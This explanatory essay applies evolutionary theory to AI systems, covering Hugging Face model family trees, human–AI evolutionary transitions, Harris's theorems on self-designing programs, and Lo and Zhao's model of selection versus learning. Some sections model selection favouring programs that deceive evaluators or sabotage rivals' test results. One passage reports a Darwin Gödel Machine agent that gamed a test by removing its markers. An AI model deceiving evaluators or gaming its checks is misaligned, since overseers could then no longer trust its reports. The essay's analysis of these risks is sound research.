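A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. Nobody needs to approve the copies, so worms have the reproductive independence that a commercial model lacks. But they usually lack variation. Boudry and Friederich say the same of most computer viruses, which reproduce without mutation or recombination. If all the worms in a network are identical, selection cannot occur until a programmer writes another version. Boudry and Friederich add that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision could start to evolve if they also had a source of variation.

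### Measuring inheritance on Hugging Face

Developers of open models leave records of which models descend from which. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to use. A model's page can name the model it came from, and the researchers used these links to draw family trees.

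One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. The IBM model has eighteen children, of which five are fine-tuned versions and thirteen are quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. Some other lineages on the site reach nearly forty generations.

Laufer and colleagues used each model's metadata, a short record that includes its licence, languages and task, as a substitute for DNA. They did not compare the models' weights. They counted the terms in each record, made rarer terms count for more, and calculated how similar two records were on a scale from 0 to 1. Other measures, and comparisons of the models' documentation, gave the same general results. They included only fine-tuned models in these comparisons, so that each had one parent. This left out merged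 models, which they liken to the offspring of sexual reproduction.

Members of a model family on Hugging Face were more alike than models picked at random, as expected with inheritance. However, two children of the same parent were on average more alike than a parent and its child. Random mutation should produce the opposite. If a parent has ten tags and each child has one changed at random, each child shares nine tags with the parent, but two children usually share only eight. If every developer instead makes the same change, the children share all ten tags with each other and only nine with the parent. The changes must therefore have had a common direction.

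The researchers also calculated a mutation rate for particular kinds of trait. For one parent and one child, it amounts to

$$\text{mutation rate} = \frac{\text{number of traits that only one of them has}}{\text{number of different traits they have between them}}$$

If the parent supports English, French and German, and the child supports English, French and Spanish, they support four languages between them. They differ on two of the four, German and Spanish, so the rate is 2/4, or 0.5. For a trait with only one value, such as a licence, the rate is 0 if the child keeps it and 1 if the child changes it. The average rate for licences was 14.98 percent over 320,065 parent-child pairs. For tasks, such as translation or text generation, it was 23 percent.

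Most changes from parent models to their descendants went in a consistent direction. Licences tended to become less restrictive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms, and the twenty most common licences can be ranked so that 84 percent of the changes among them go the same way. Models that supported many languages had descendants that listed only a few, or only English. The parents' documentation was about twice as long as the children's, and about 30 percent of the derivative models had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

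A single score for heredity would mislead because models pass on some traits more reliably than others. Children kept their parent's licence about 85 percent of the time and its task about 77 percent of the time, while ordinary fine-tuning leaves the basic layout of the network unchanged. The licence and task figures are weak evidence of how faithfully a model's abilities pass to its descendants. Developers choose the licence, and two siblings may have similar records partly because the same software filled them in. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the website affect what developers report.

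How much natural selection there was is also unclear, because the mutation rates don't measure it. Laufer and colleagues interpret the trends as responses to environmental pressures, such as demand for products in English. But a change between parent and child belongs to the second term of the Price equation, which measures changes during transmission, while the first measures selection. If every model had exactly two children, and 15 percent of the children switched to a freer licence, freer licences would spread even though every model was equally fit. To find selection, one would have to show that models with a certain trait have more descendants because of it. Selection is still likely, because the family trees contain variation, inheritance and very unequal numbers of children.

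### Humans and AI as one unit

Rainey has proposed that a person and an AI system could together become a single unit of selection, rather than the person being only the system's breeder or environment. Such mergers have happened before, as when two kinds of microbe that had reproduced separately began to reproduce as one, which gave rise to the complex cells of animals and plants. Biologists call an event of this kind an evolutionary transition in individuality.

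A partnership between humans and AI would have to reproduce and pass on its characteristics before selection could improve it, but these abilities themselves seem to need an evolutionary explanation. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that the surroundings can provide these abilities at first, which he calls ecological scaffolding.

Rainey describes an experiment in which colleagues put a mixture of red and green bacteria into each of sixty wells. Every 48 hours they chose thirty of the mixtures and used two samples of about a hundred cells from each to fill sixty new wells. The green bacteria grew faster, and when the researchers chose mixtures at random, green had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they chose the mixtures closest to equal numbers of red and green, both colours persisted. The bacteria could not reproduce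 as a pair, but the wells and the transfers made the mixtures into a Darwinian population.

For humans, the scaffold could be a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy what their devices had learned onto their children's devices. Each person and device would form a pair that differed from other pairs and resembled the pair it came from. If some pairs had more children because of how the person and the device interacted, selection would act on the pairs. Rainey expects that the partners would become more dependent on each other until the law was no longer necessary. He notes that parents already pass on phones with the apps and information on them.

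One could say much the same of hammers, which people also inherit and whose use also affects their lives. Rainey accepts the comparison up to a point, but he thinks people would come to depend on AI much faster because it can learn from its user and respond immediately.

Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg returned to the subject in *PNAS* in 2025. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, they argue that humans and AI could come to function as a single evolutionary individual, and that the outcome depends on how societies govern AI. In his 2026 paper, Rainey calls a transition "autogenic" if the new component originated within the lineage it joins, as AI did among humans. He also considers AI systems that reproduce by themselves and later partner with people. By contrast, a central AI system that never reproduced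 could change which humans have children, but it would not create human–AI pairs that have offspring.

Rainey warns that humans might not be the dominant partner. In the ancient merger of two microbes, one gave rise to the cell's nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

Very little of what the proposal requires exists today. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains that human–AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and transmit their organisation. But millions of unrelated people use the same few models, and having a child doesn't create a new one. Companies also update their models many times in a human generation. Even if a child inherited a copy of a parent's assistant, the updates might replace most of it before the child became a parent. A law would have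 to protect the inherited part, and those who wrote the law or supplied the updates could influence what people passed on. Rainey himself doubts that the inherited information could ever be free of outside influence.

Selection on pairs of people and AI assistants might also not merge each pair into a single individual. Prieto argues in *Individuality and Selection Redux* that something can be a unit of selection without being an individual. A person and an assistant might therefore succeed or fail together while remaining as separate as a farmer and a dog.

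Businesses could change faster, because they wouldn't have to wait for people to have children. Rainey suggests that a firm might encode its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system, which someone could copy to a new place with new staff. If the new firm resembled the old one, firms would have gained the heredity and reproduction they ordinarily lack. Competition could then favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most successors, and firms might keep the employees who complied best with the system.

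## When selection raises fitness in machines that design their successors

A population can evolve without becoming fitter on average. Copying errors can cancel the effect of selection, as in the case of the faulty installer, or outweigh it. AI systems that design their successors might make far larger changes than copying errors do, so it isn't obvious that selection among them would raise their average fitness. Biologists have a theorem about when average fitness must rise, and Harris has tried to extend the mathematics to AI.

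### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The theorem follows from the Price equation, which earlier separated the effect of selection from that of the faulty installer. It takes only a few steps to derive. Divide a population into types. Type $n$ makes up a share $x_n$ of the population, has fitness $f_n$, and has a value $z_n$ of some trait, such as size. The population's mean fitness is $\bar f = \sum_n x_n f_n$. As in the replicator dynamics, the offspring of type $n$ make up a share $x_n f_n/\bar f$ of the next generation. Let $z'_n$ be the average value of the trait among those offspring. The new average of the trait is the sum of $z'_n$ over all types, weighted by these new shares. Subtracting the old average and rearranging gives

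$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_n \left(\frac{x_n f_n}{\bar f} - x_n\right) z_n + \sum_n \frac{x_n f_n}{\bar f}\,(z'_n - z_n)$$

The first sum is the effect of selection and equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, $f/\bar f$. The second sum is the change from parents to offspring, which in biology usually comes from mutation.

Now let the trait be fitness itself. The covariance of $f/\bar f$ with $f$ is the variance of fitness divided by its mean. If there is no mutation, the second sum is zero, and

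$$\Delta \bar f = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f} \geq 0$$

A variance can't be negative, so mean fitness never falls, and it rises as long as types with different fitnesses remain. This is a version of R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930.

Suppose two types have fitness 1 and 3 and each makes up half of the population. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the mean rises by 1/2, to 2.5. The fitter type now makes up three quarters of the population, which gives the same mean. Over the next two generations, the mean rises to 2.8 and then to about 2.93. The gains shrink as the less fit type disappears, and the mean can never exceed 3, since selection alone doesn't create new types.

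Mutation can make mean fitness fall despite selection. If half of the fitter type's offspring are of the less fit type, selection still adds 0.5 to the mean in the first generation, but mutation subtracts 0.75, so the mean falls from 2 to 1.75. It keeps falling towards 1.5, where the two effects balance.

Fisher considered his theorem exact and very general, which puzzled later biologists because mean fitness often fails to rise. According to *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015), the theorem holds exactly for the total change in mean fitness only under very restrictive assumptions. Price resolved the puzzle by showing that Fisher had divided the total change into parts. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) states the theorem as a result about only the part due to selection. Any change in fitness from other causes, such as mutation or a worse environment,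 is counted separately.

### Survival of the flattest

Mutation can even make a less fit type win. Picture fitness as the height of a landscape in which neighbouring points are similar genotypes. A population on a tall, narrow peak loses many of its offspring to the low ground around it, because even a small mutation takes them off the peak. On a low, broad peak, most mutants are nearly as fit as their parents. Harris gives a formula for the case where both the mutations and the fall in fitness away from the peak follow a bell curve. In the long run, the population on a peak multiplies each generation by

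$$\lambda = f_{\max}\left(\frac{2}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\nu}}\right)^{d/2}$$

Here $f_{\max}$ is the height of the peak and $d$ is the number of dimensions in which genotypes can vary. The ratio $\nu$ is the variance of the mutations divided by the squared width of the peak. If there are no mutations, $\nu$ is zero, the fraction in brackets is 1, and only height matters. In two dimensions, two peaks might compare as follows:

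| Peak | Height | $\nu$ | Fraction left after mutation | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall and narrow | 2 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Low and broad | 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.09 |

The population on the tall peak shrinks, even though its best members are fitter than any on the low peak. If the two populations start at the same size, the one on the low peak is about 34 times as large after ten generations. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) derives the same trade-off between height and width for populations that change continuously instead of in generations.

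Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and colleagues tested the idea on digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing resources. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), they bred 40 pairs of populations from 40 ancestors, and one population in each pair mutated at four times the rate of the other. The results confirmed that selection favours the group of related genotypes with the highest average replication rate. As Caltech explained, a slower replicator can therefore win if mutations harm it less than they harm a faster one. Wilke and Adami (2003) add that a population's average fitness can rise this way even while its members replicate more slowly. Harris also cites experiments in which viruses behaved as the theory predicts.

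### A tree of programs

The simplest model assumes that a mutation from one genotype to another is as likely as the reverse mutation. This is reasonable for DNA, but a program that designs a better program is unlikely to have descendants that redesign the original. The number of programs to explore is also enormous. Harris calculates that the number of possible programs that fit in a terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, though nearly all of them would crash or run forever without producing a result.

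Harris therefore arranges programs in an infinite tree. The root is one program, and branches lead from each program to the successors it might design. No path leads back to an earlier program, so even an exact copy counts as a new point on the tree. Each program has a fixed probability of designing each possible successor, and its fitness is again the computing that humans give its descendants.

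If a program has 10 units of computing and a fitness of 2, its successors get 20 units. If the program designs successor A with probability 0.7 and successor B with probability 0.3, A gets 14 units and B gets 6. Each generation, the total computing is multiplied by the mean fitness of the programs then running.

These rules alone don't make fitness rise. In the simplest tree, each program designs exactly one successor. If every successor is half as fit as its parent, mean fitness falls towards zero. Selection can't prevent this, because the programs in each generation are all the same. Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI to design successors worse than itself, but notes that a temporary loss of fitness might be necessary for later success. A program could also be good at the job its evaluators test but bad at designing programs.

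### Lineage exponents

A program's own fitness is thus a poor guide to how its descendants will do, which is why Harris uses the lineage exponent. Give program $n$ one unit of computing, and let $Z_n(s)$ be the total that its descendants have after $s$ generations. The lineage exponent is

$$g_n = \lim_{s \to \infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

A lineage with an exponent of 2 doubles every generation in the long run. The exponent is the geometric mean, over the generations, of the average fitness within the lineage. (Some lineages never settle into a steady rate of growth, and for these Harris uses an upper and a lower exponent.)

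A descendant can never have a higher exponent than its ancestor. Suppose a mediocre program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of designing a brilliant successor, whose lineage triples every generation. The brilliant lineage starts with a thousandth of the computing, but tripling makes up for that in about seven generations. Its members are also descendants of the mediocre program, so the mediocre program's exponent is at least 3 too. A child's exponent can be lower than its parent's, however, because the child's lineage may not include the fast-growing branch that gave the parent its high exponent.

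In one of Harris's examples, each program designs one of two successors with equal probability. One successor is fitter than its parent, and the other is less fit by the same amount. The root has a fitness of 1. The change is 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, which keeps fitness between 0 and 2. Each program's name records the steps that led to it, with 1 for a step up and 0 for a step down:

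| Program | Fitness | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 01 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 00 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each exponent is the fitness that the program's best descendants approach. For program 10, that fitness is 1.25 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, or 1.5. Its lineage eventually grows by almost half every generation, but its share of the population tends to zero because the best branch nearly doubles. The descendants of program 0 make up half the population in the first generation, a quarter in the second, a tenth in the third and about 4 percent in the fourth. In the end, only programs that have taken every step up can have lasting descendants. Harris calls this process winnowing.

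In this tree, the fittest program in each generation also has the highest exponent, but that isn't always so, even in bacteria. Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, revived a frozen sample from generation 500 of a long experiment. In that sample, the ancestors of the bacteria that later took over were 6.3 percent less fit than rivals that later died out. If the gap had stayed the same, the less fit bacteria would have gone extinct in about 350 generations.

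The researchers restarted evolution from two eventual winners and two eventual losers, with ten populations from each. After 883 generations, the winners' descendants were on average about 2.1 percent fitter than the losers' descendants. The losers had acquired a mutation that helped them early on but made a later, very useful mutation worthless to them.

This may not be typical. *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* found that short-term fitness mostly predicted which strains did well over a longer period.

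AI agents that rewrite their own code show a similar mismatch. The Darwin Gödel Machine and a related system choose which agents to modify partly by their scores on programming problems. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested how well the two systems' scores predicted the best result among an agent's descendants. On two sets of problems, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The researchers' own estimate, which pools the test results of an agent's descendants, had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. To avoid circularity, they left out the branch containing the best descendant.

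Wang and colleagues predicted the best score reached before the computing budget runs out, not a lineage exponent. Their work still supports the more general point that an agent's current performance can differ considerably from its value as an ancestor.

### Locked copies

Harris has to add an assumption about the programs to guarantee that fitness rises. One candidate is that every program has at least some fixed probability, $\eta$, of designing a successor no less fit than itself. Then, if $f^*$ is the upper limit of the fitness that programs in the tree can reach, the geometric mean of the population's mean fitness eventually stays at or above $\eta f^*$. This lower bound on long-run growth may be very small. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $f^* = 4$, it is only 0.4, which would let the population shrink by more than half every generation. Mean fitness can also keep swinging up and down.

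A stronger assumption, which Harris calls $\eta$-locking, is that every program has a probability of at least $\eta$ of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and never designs anything except further locked copies. We can see what this does by adding it to the line of programs in which each successor is half as fit as its parent. Suppose that the root has a fitness of 4 and that a tenth of each unlocked program's offspring are locked copies:

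| Generation | Mean fitness without locking | Mean fitness with locking | Share of locked copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.125 | 3.8 | 99% |

The new designs are as bad as before, and mean fitness falls at first. But the locked copies of the root quadruple every generation and soon outnumber everything else.

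Harris proves that this works in general. If $\eta$-locking holds and reachable fitness has an upper limit $f^*$ above zero, mean fitness converges to $f^*$. The share of the population whose fitness is within any chosen distance of $f^*$, however small, also converges to 100 percent.

The proof compares locked copies whose fitness is above a threshold just below the limit with all other programs. With $f^* = 4$ and $\eta = 0.1$ again, the threshold could be 3.9. Some program in the tree must have a fitness above 3.9, and its locked copies multiply by more than 3.9 every generation. In the other group, programs at or below the threshold multiply by at most 3.9. Unlocked programs above it multiply by at most 4, but at least a tenth of their offspring are locked copies that join the first group, so the offspring that remain are at most 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 times as many as their parents. The high-fitness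 locked copies therefore grow faster than the rest and eventually make up almost the whole population. The same argument works for any threshold between 3.9 and 4.

The limit $f^*$ is only the best fitness in this particular tree, so it equals the root's fitness if no program ever designs anything better than the root. Locking preserves good designs that turn up, but doesn't make the programs better designers. It also means that almost all the computing eventually goes to programs that design nothing new.

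The result fails without an upper limit on fitness. Suppose each record-breaking program is so much fitter than all earlier ones that its offspring vastly outnumber theirs. A tenth of its offspring are locked copies, one percent are the next record-breaker, and the other 89 percent can't reproduce at all. Almost 89 percent of the population then has zero fitness in every generation, although the mean keeps climbing because the locked copies are so fit. Harris doesn't know whether the mean could keep dropping back to low values in other trees of this kind. Humans set fitness in the model, so they could impose a limit by capping the computing that any program's descendants receive.

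### Usefulness and deception

High fitness is good for humans only if the fittest programs are also useful. Harris lets programs of the same fitness differ in usefulness, and writes $\mu(f)$ for the average usefulness of programs with fitness $f$. If this average is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, and the conditions of the locking theorem hold, then the expected usefulness of the population converges to $\mu(f^*)$.

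As selection raises fitness, the population's average usefulness moves towards that of the fittest programs, which may not be the most useful. For example, programs with a fitness of 3 might be worth ten points to their users on average, while the fittest programs, with a fitness of 4, are worth only six because they are better at impressing evaluators than at working. The population's average usefulness would then move towards six.

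The lower limit matters because a single program might cause a catastrophe. Harris illustrates this by setting usefulness equal to the logarithm of fitness, so that a program with zero fitness has a usefulness of minus infinity. One such program then outweighs all the good ones, however small its share of the population. A developer who cares about the worst program as well as the average one can't rely on the theorem.

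For the result on deception, Harris splits each program into two parts, a capability and a strategy for deceiving evaluators, and assumes that they evolve independently and that fitness is the sum of their contributions. With locking and a limit on fitness, both contributions then converge to their highest reachable values. Suppose that capability can contribute at most 5 and deception at most 2. The maximum fitness is then 7, which a program reaches only by being both as capable and as deceptive as possible. The most capable honest program has a fitness of 5. If it and the program with fitness 7 start with equal numbers of locked copies, the deceptive program has about 29 times as many copies after ten generations.

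This result depends heavily on the assumption that the contributions of deception and real work to fitness can be added together. If deceiving uses computing that a program needs for its real work, the fittest program may deceive little or not at all. If evaluators detect some kinds of deception and withdraw computing, those kinds reduce fitness and selection works against them, though it would still favour any deception that evaluators miss.

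In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that deception doesn't affect the fitness of today's language models, because how well a deployed model deceives people doesn't affect its future propagation. He seems right about ordinary conversations, which don't produce successor models. But deception would affect fitness if a developer used people's ratings to decide which model to build on next, which is the kind of decision Harris's fitness function describes.

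### Fixed criteria and isolated lineages

In the model, a program's fitness never changes, so a locked copy is worth as much computing in its thousandth generation as in its first. Humans, by contrast, usually compare an AI model with the best alternative and stop running it when something better appears. If the standard rises as the population improves, old copies lose fitness and can no longer serve as a reserve. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) allows the evaluator, the environment and the method of generating changes to vary over time. It doesn't assume that the changes an evaluator accepts make a system more capable or safer.

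Fitness in the model also doesn't depend on which other programs are running. If it did, mean fitness could fall even without mutation or redesign. Suppose some programs sabotage their rivals' test results. When saboteurs make up a share $s$ of the population, honest programs have fitness $3 - 2s$ and saboteurs have fitness $4 - 2s$. Saboteurs are always fitter by 1, so they take over, and mean fitness falls from 3 to 2. This is consistent with Fisher's theorem, because selection by itself still raises the mean in every generation. But the spread of sabotage lowers everyone's fitness by more than selection raises the mean.

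The programs also can't adapt how they design successors to what their rivals or evaluators do. A real AI system might detect which behaviour its evaluators reward and design successors accordingly, which could make deception more of a problem than the model suggests. In *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, Vallier (2025) observes that players in game theory choose strategically but don't control their own replication, while replicators in evolutionary theory don't choose strategically. He proposes a theory that covers both strategic choice and replication, since AI systems pursue objectives and their numbers depend on how well they perform.

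The tree also rules out merging, borrowing code and learning from other lineages, as Harris acknowledges. These practices are already common: developers merge open models, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes coding agents that modify themselves using evidence from several lineages instead of only their own failures. A lineage that winnowing would eliminate could still pass a good idea to the one that replaces it, without this counting in its exponent.

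Finally, the model assumes that computing can be divided without limit. A design with a probability of one in a billion always gets a billionth of the computing, and will eventually take over if its lineage grows fastest. Real developers run a limited number of programs and might never produce that design. Even if they did, Harris's theorems describe what happens after an unlimited number of generations, not how many generations are enough. Lo and Zhao prove that adaptation by selection alone can take arbitrarily long when the best variants are rare at the start.

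## Whether machines would evolve faster than humans

Many people have expected machines to evolve much faster than living things, and the idea is older than the computer.

### From steam engines to AI

In an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler compared the lever, which he imagined as the ancestor of all machines, with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world. He wrote that machines had made "gigantic strides" while animals and plants progressed slowly. His 1872 novel *Erewhon* includes a fictional treatise whose writer calls the most advanced machines creatures of "the last five minutes" and asks what they would become in another twenty million years if they had come so far in a thousand.

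Engineers improved steam engines, which did not copy themselves or design their successors. The progress from the lever to the *Great Eastern* therefore shows how fast humans can improve machines, but not how fast machines would evolve without engineers.

Farmer and Belin (1990), a physicist and a lawyer, predicted in *Artificial Life* that within fifty to a hundred years there would be artificial organisms that people had originally designed but that would evolve into something else. These organisms would have at least partial conscious control over their own reproduction, so they could pass on what they had learned and would change extremely quickly. Farmer and Belin compared the likely effect with two earlier accelerations. The first self-reproducing organisms made it possible to pass patterns on to the future, and human culture made it possible to pass on knowledge acquired during a lifetime.

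In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete with self-improving machines. In the 2026 news release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Luc Steels called the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming".

### Five possible advantages

Machines might evolve faster than humans for several reasons, which don't apply equally to every machine.

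The simplest reason machines might evolve faster than humans is that their generations can be shorter. A variant that starts as one in a million and leaves 1 percent more offspring than its rival needs about 1,390 generations to make up half of the population. For humans, at 25 years per generation, that is nearly 35,000 years, even ignoring the complications of sexual reproduction. For a program that people copy once a day, it is less than four years.

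A human child gets only half of each parent's genes, so reproduction breaks up combinations that selection has favored. An exact copy of a program keeps everything that made the original successful, but it contains nothing new.

Software can also inherit what its ancestors learned. A blacksmith's children don't inherit their parent's strong arms. For that to happen, the blacksmith's body would have to find the DNA changes that produce strong arms and make them in its eggs or sperm. A neural network avoids this problem because training directly changes the weights that developers copy. *Instrumental succession* compares even a model's initial training on human text to Lamarckian inheritance. Words and combinations of words that people use often are also common in the training text, so they become part of the model's structure.

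The same paper distinguishes this from the Baldwin effect, in which learned behaviour helps animals survive and selection then favours genes that make the behaviour easier to learn. The behaviour may eventually become an instinct, but only after the right genetic variants have arisen and spread. A copied network has the learned behaviour immediately, along with anything its parent learned wrongly.

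A fourth advantage is that intelligent designers can choose which variants to make. Farmer and Belin imagine a giraffe that can't pass on its stretched neck, but realises that longer necks would help its offspring and alters their genes. Design could matter even more for software, because small changes easily break conventional programs, which Farmer and Belin saw as an obstacle to spontaneous evolution. If one in 10,000 random changes helps and one in ten designed changes does, a designer needs on average a thousandth as many attempts to find an improvement.

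Finally, machines can take working components from unrelated machines. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, an account of the paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, compares this to the way bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different lineages. Animals very rarely get useful genes this way. The three researchers argue that a large language model could predict what it needs to replicate and survive, and then find code that provides it. An agent can often use a tool written for another agent, but a layer from one neural network will not usually work inside an unrelated one.

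The last three advantages come largely from intelligence. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry restates an argument he developed with Friederich, that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. If they are right, much of what would make machine evolution fast would also make it less like natural selection.

### A model of selection, learning and search

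Lo and Zhao compare the speed of selection, inherited learning and deliberate search in a single mathematical model. In each generation, every individual chooses one of two actions, as if betting on wet or dry weather. The weather is the same for everyone. Individuals that bet correctly leave $m$ offspring, and the others leave none.

Members of a lineage inherit a probability $f$ of betting on wet weather. If the weather is wet with probability $p$, the expected logarithm of a large lineage's growth in one generation is

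$$I_p(f) = \log m + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

This is the logarithm of the geometric mean, which determines long-run growth. It is highest when $f = p$, so if 80 percent of generations are wet, a lineage does best when 80 percent of its members bet on wet weather. A lineage whose members all bet on wet weather would grow faster in wet generations, but the first dry generation would wipe it out.

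The growth that a lineage loses by using $f$ instead of $p$ is

$$R_p(f) = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Lo and Zhao call this loss "growth regret". The same formula appears in information theory, where it measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Near the best behaviour, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between $f$ and $p$, so halving the gap cuts the loss to about a quarter.

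Now suppose that the climate changes permanently, so that the best behaviour moves from $p_{\text{old}}$ to $p_{\text{new}}$. A small adapted lineage already has the new best behaviour, and everyone else still has the old one. Lo and Zhao consider three ways in which the population could adapt:

- In Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behaviour. The population adapts only because the adapted lineage grows faster than the other.
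- In Lamarckian evolution, the other lineage also learns. Each generation closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the remaining gap and passes on the result.
- In agent-directed evolution, the other lineage also makes $n$ variants of its behaviour before it learns. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, between zero and a maximum $\rho$, and an evaluator picks the best. A low $\rho$ represents a hard problem, in which no single attempt can achieve much.

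The speed of each is a rate $\kappa$. In the long run, the population's growth regret typically shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\kappa}$ every generation. The three rates are

$$\kappa_D = 2R_{p_{\text{new}}}(p_{\text{old}}), \qquad \kappa_L = -2\log(1-\lambda), \qquad \kappa_A = \kappa_L + 2G_n(\rho)$$

Here $G_n(\rho)$ is the average gain from search. It equals the expected value of $-\log(1-\rho U^*)$, where $U^*$ is the largest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1. When $\rho = 1$, the easiest case, the average gain is $1 + 1/2 + \cdots + 1/n$.

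### Three speeds in one example

Suppose the chance of wet weather rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and one lineage adapts its bets to match while another still bets on wet weather half of the time. In a wet generation, the adapted lineage grows 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as much as the other. In a dry one, it grows only 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as much. Over ten generations, eight of them wet, it grows $1.6^8 \times 0.4^2$, or about 6.9, times as much. The logarithm of its growth is therefore higher by an average of about 0.193 per generation, which is the other lineage's growth regret.

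If learning closes half of the gap in each generation, and agent-directed evolution adds the best of four variants on the easiest kind of problem, the rates are:

| Mechanism | Calculation | Long-run rate | Share of the loss left after one more generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2 × 0.193 | 0.39 | 68% |
| With learning | −2 log 0.5 | 1.39 | 25% |
| With learning and search | 1.39 + 2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) | 5.55 | 0.4% |

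With learning, the lineage that started at 50 percent bets on wet weather 65 percent of the time in the next generation, then 72.5 percent, then 76.25 percent. With search as well, the best of four variants closes 80 percent of the gap on average and learning halves the rest. The lineage therefore gets from 50 percent to about 77 percent in a single generation. (The typical loss shrinks by even more than this average suggests, because some attempts land very close to 80 percent.)

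Additional variants bring diminishing returns. The first four raise the rate by 4.17, but the next four raise it by only 1.27. On a harder problem, where a variant can close at most half of the gap, the rate in this example could not exceed 2.77 even with a million variants.

### When the better type is rare

Selection can only spread behaviour that some individuals already have. If one individual in 10,000 is adapted when the climate changes, its lineage needs about 48 generations of average weather to become half of the population. For much of that time, the population hardly improves. Each tenfold reduction in the starting number adds about 12 generations. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. If no individual is adapted, selection cannot start, because the model leaves out mutation. Learning puts an upper limit on the delay, however rare the adapted type is, because the other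 lineage can improve without being replaced.

Lo and Zhao simulated a smaller change, from 0.4 to 0.6, with one adapted individual in 10,000 and learning that closes a tenth of the gap. Selection alone took about 145 generations on average to remove 99 percent of the loss, while selection with learning took 22. Adding one variant per generation that could close at most half of the gap cut this to 6.2 generations, and adding ten cut it to 3.9.

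Learning isn't always faster than selection. In the example with wet weather rising to 0.8, it has a higher long-run rate only if it closes more than about 17.5 percent of the gap in each generation. The general condition is

$$\lambda > 1 - e^{-\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the adapted lineage's growth advantage, here 0.193. When this condition holds, Lo and Zhao's Theorem 4 ranks agent-directed evolution fastest in the long run, Lamarckian evolution next and Darwinian evolution last.

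Learning can slow a population down even though selection continues to act on it. Learning makes the less adapted lineage more like its rival, so the rival stops gaining on it. The population then improves only as fast as the slow learners close the rest of the gap. In the simulations, when learning closed only 1 percent of the gap per generation, the population needed 223 generations, compared with 145 under selection alone.

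The threshold matters less when the adapted type is very rare. In the wet-weather example, with one adapted individual in 10,000 and learning that closes a tenth of the gap, learning stays ahead of selection for about a hundred generations of average weather, and by then almost no loss remains in either case. If half the population is adapted at the start, selection alone gets ahead after about fifteen generations.

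### Faster progress towards the wrong target

So far, the evaluator has always picked the variant closest to the best behaviour. Lo and Zhao's Theorem 5 describes what happens if the evaluator has the wrong target and both search and learning use that target. The lineage improves as fast as before by the evaluator's measure, and more variants still speed it up, but it ends up at the wrong behaviour.

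For example, suppose the evaluator's target is to place 70 percent of bets on wet weather, when the right proportion is 80 percent. The lineage soon reaches 70 percent and stays there, with a permanent loss of about 0.026 per generation, compared with 0.193 before the search began. If the target were 30 percent, the loss would rise to about 0.534, nearly three times the original. Making more variants would only get the lineage to the wrong target sooner.

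Selection eventually corrects the population's error, because reproduction depends on the actual weather and not on the evaluator's assessment of it. The correction is slowest when the evaluator is nearly right. An adapted lineage that starts as one in 10,000 needs about 350 generations to become half of the population when its rivals are at 70 percent, compared with 48 when they stay at 50 percent. The correction also requires that an adapted lineage exist.

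Many AI systems might not have this safeguard. If a developer uses the same faulty score both to improve agents and to decide which ones to copy, an agent that works better but scores worse won't be copied. In one example of a faulty score, which Lo and Zhao recount, an agent produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on.

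### Generations take time

Lo and Zhao measure speed per generation, but the claim that machines would evolve faster than humans is about speed per year. In the example, learning half of the gap is about 3.6 times as fast as selection alone, so selection alone would be as fast per year if its generations were about 3.6 times shorter.

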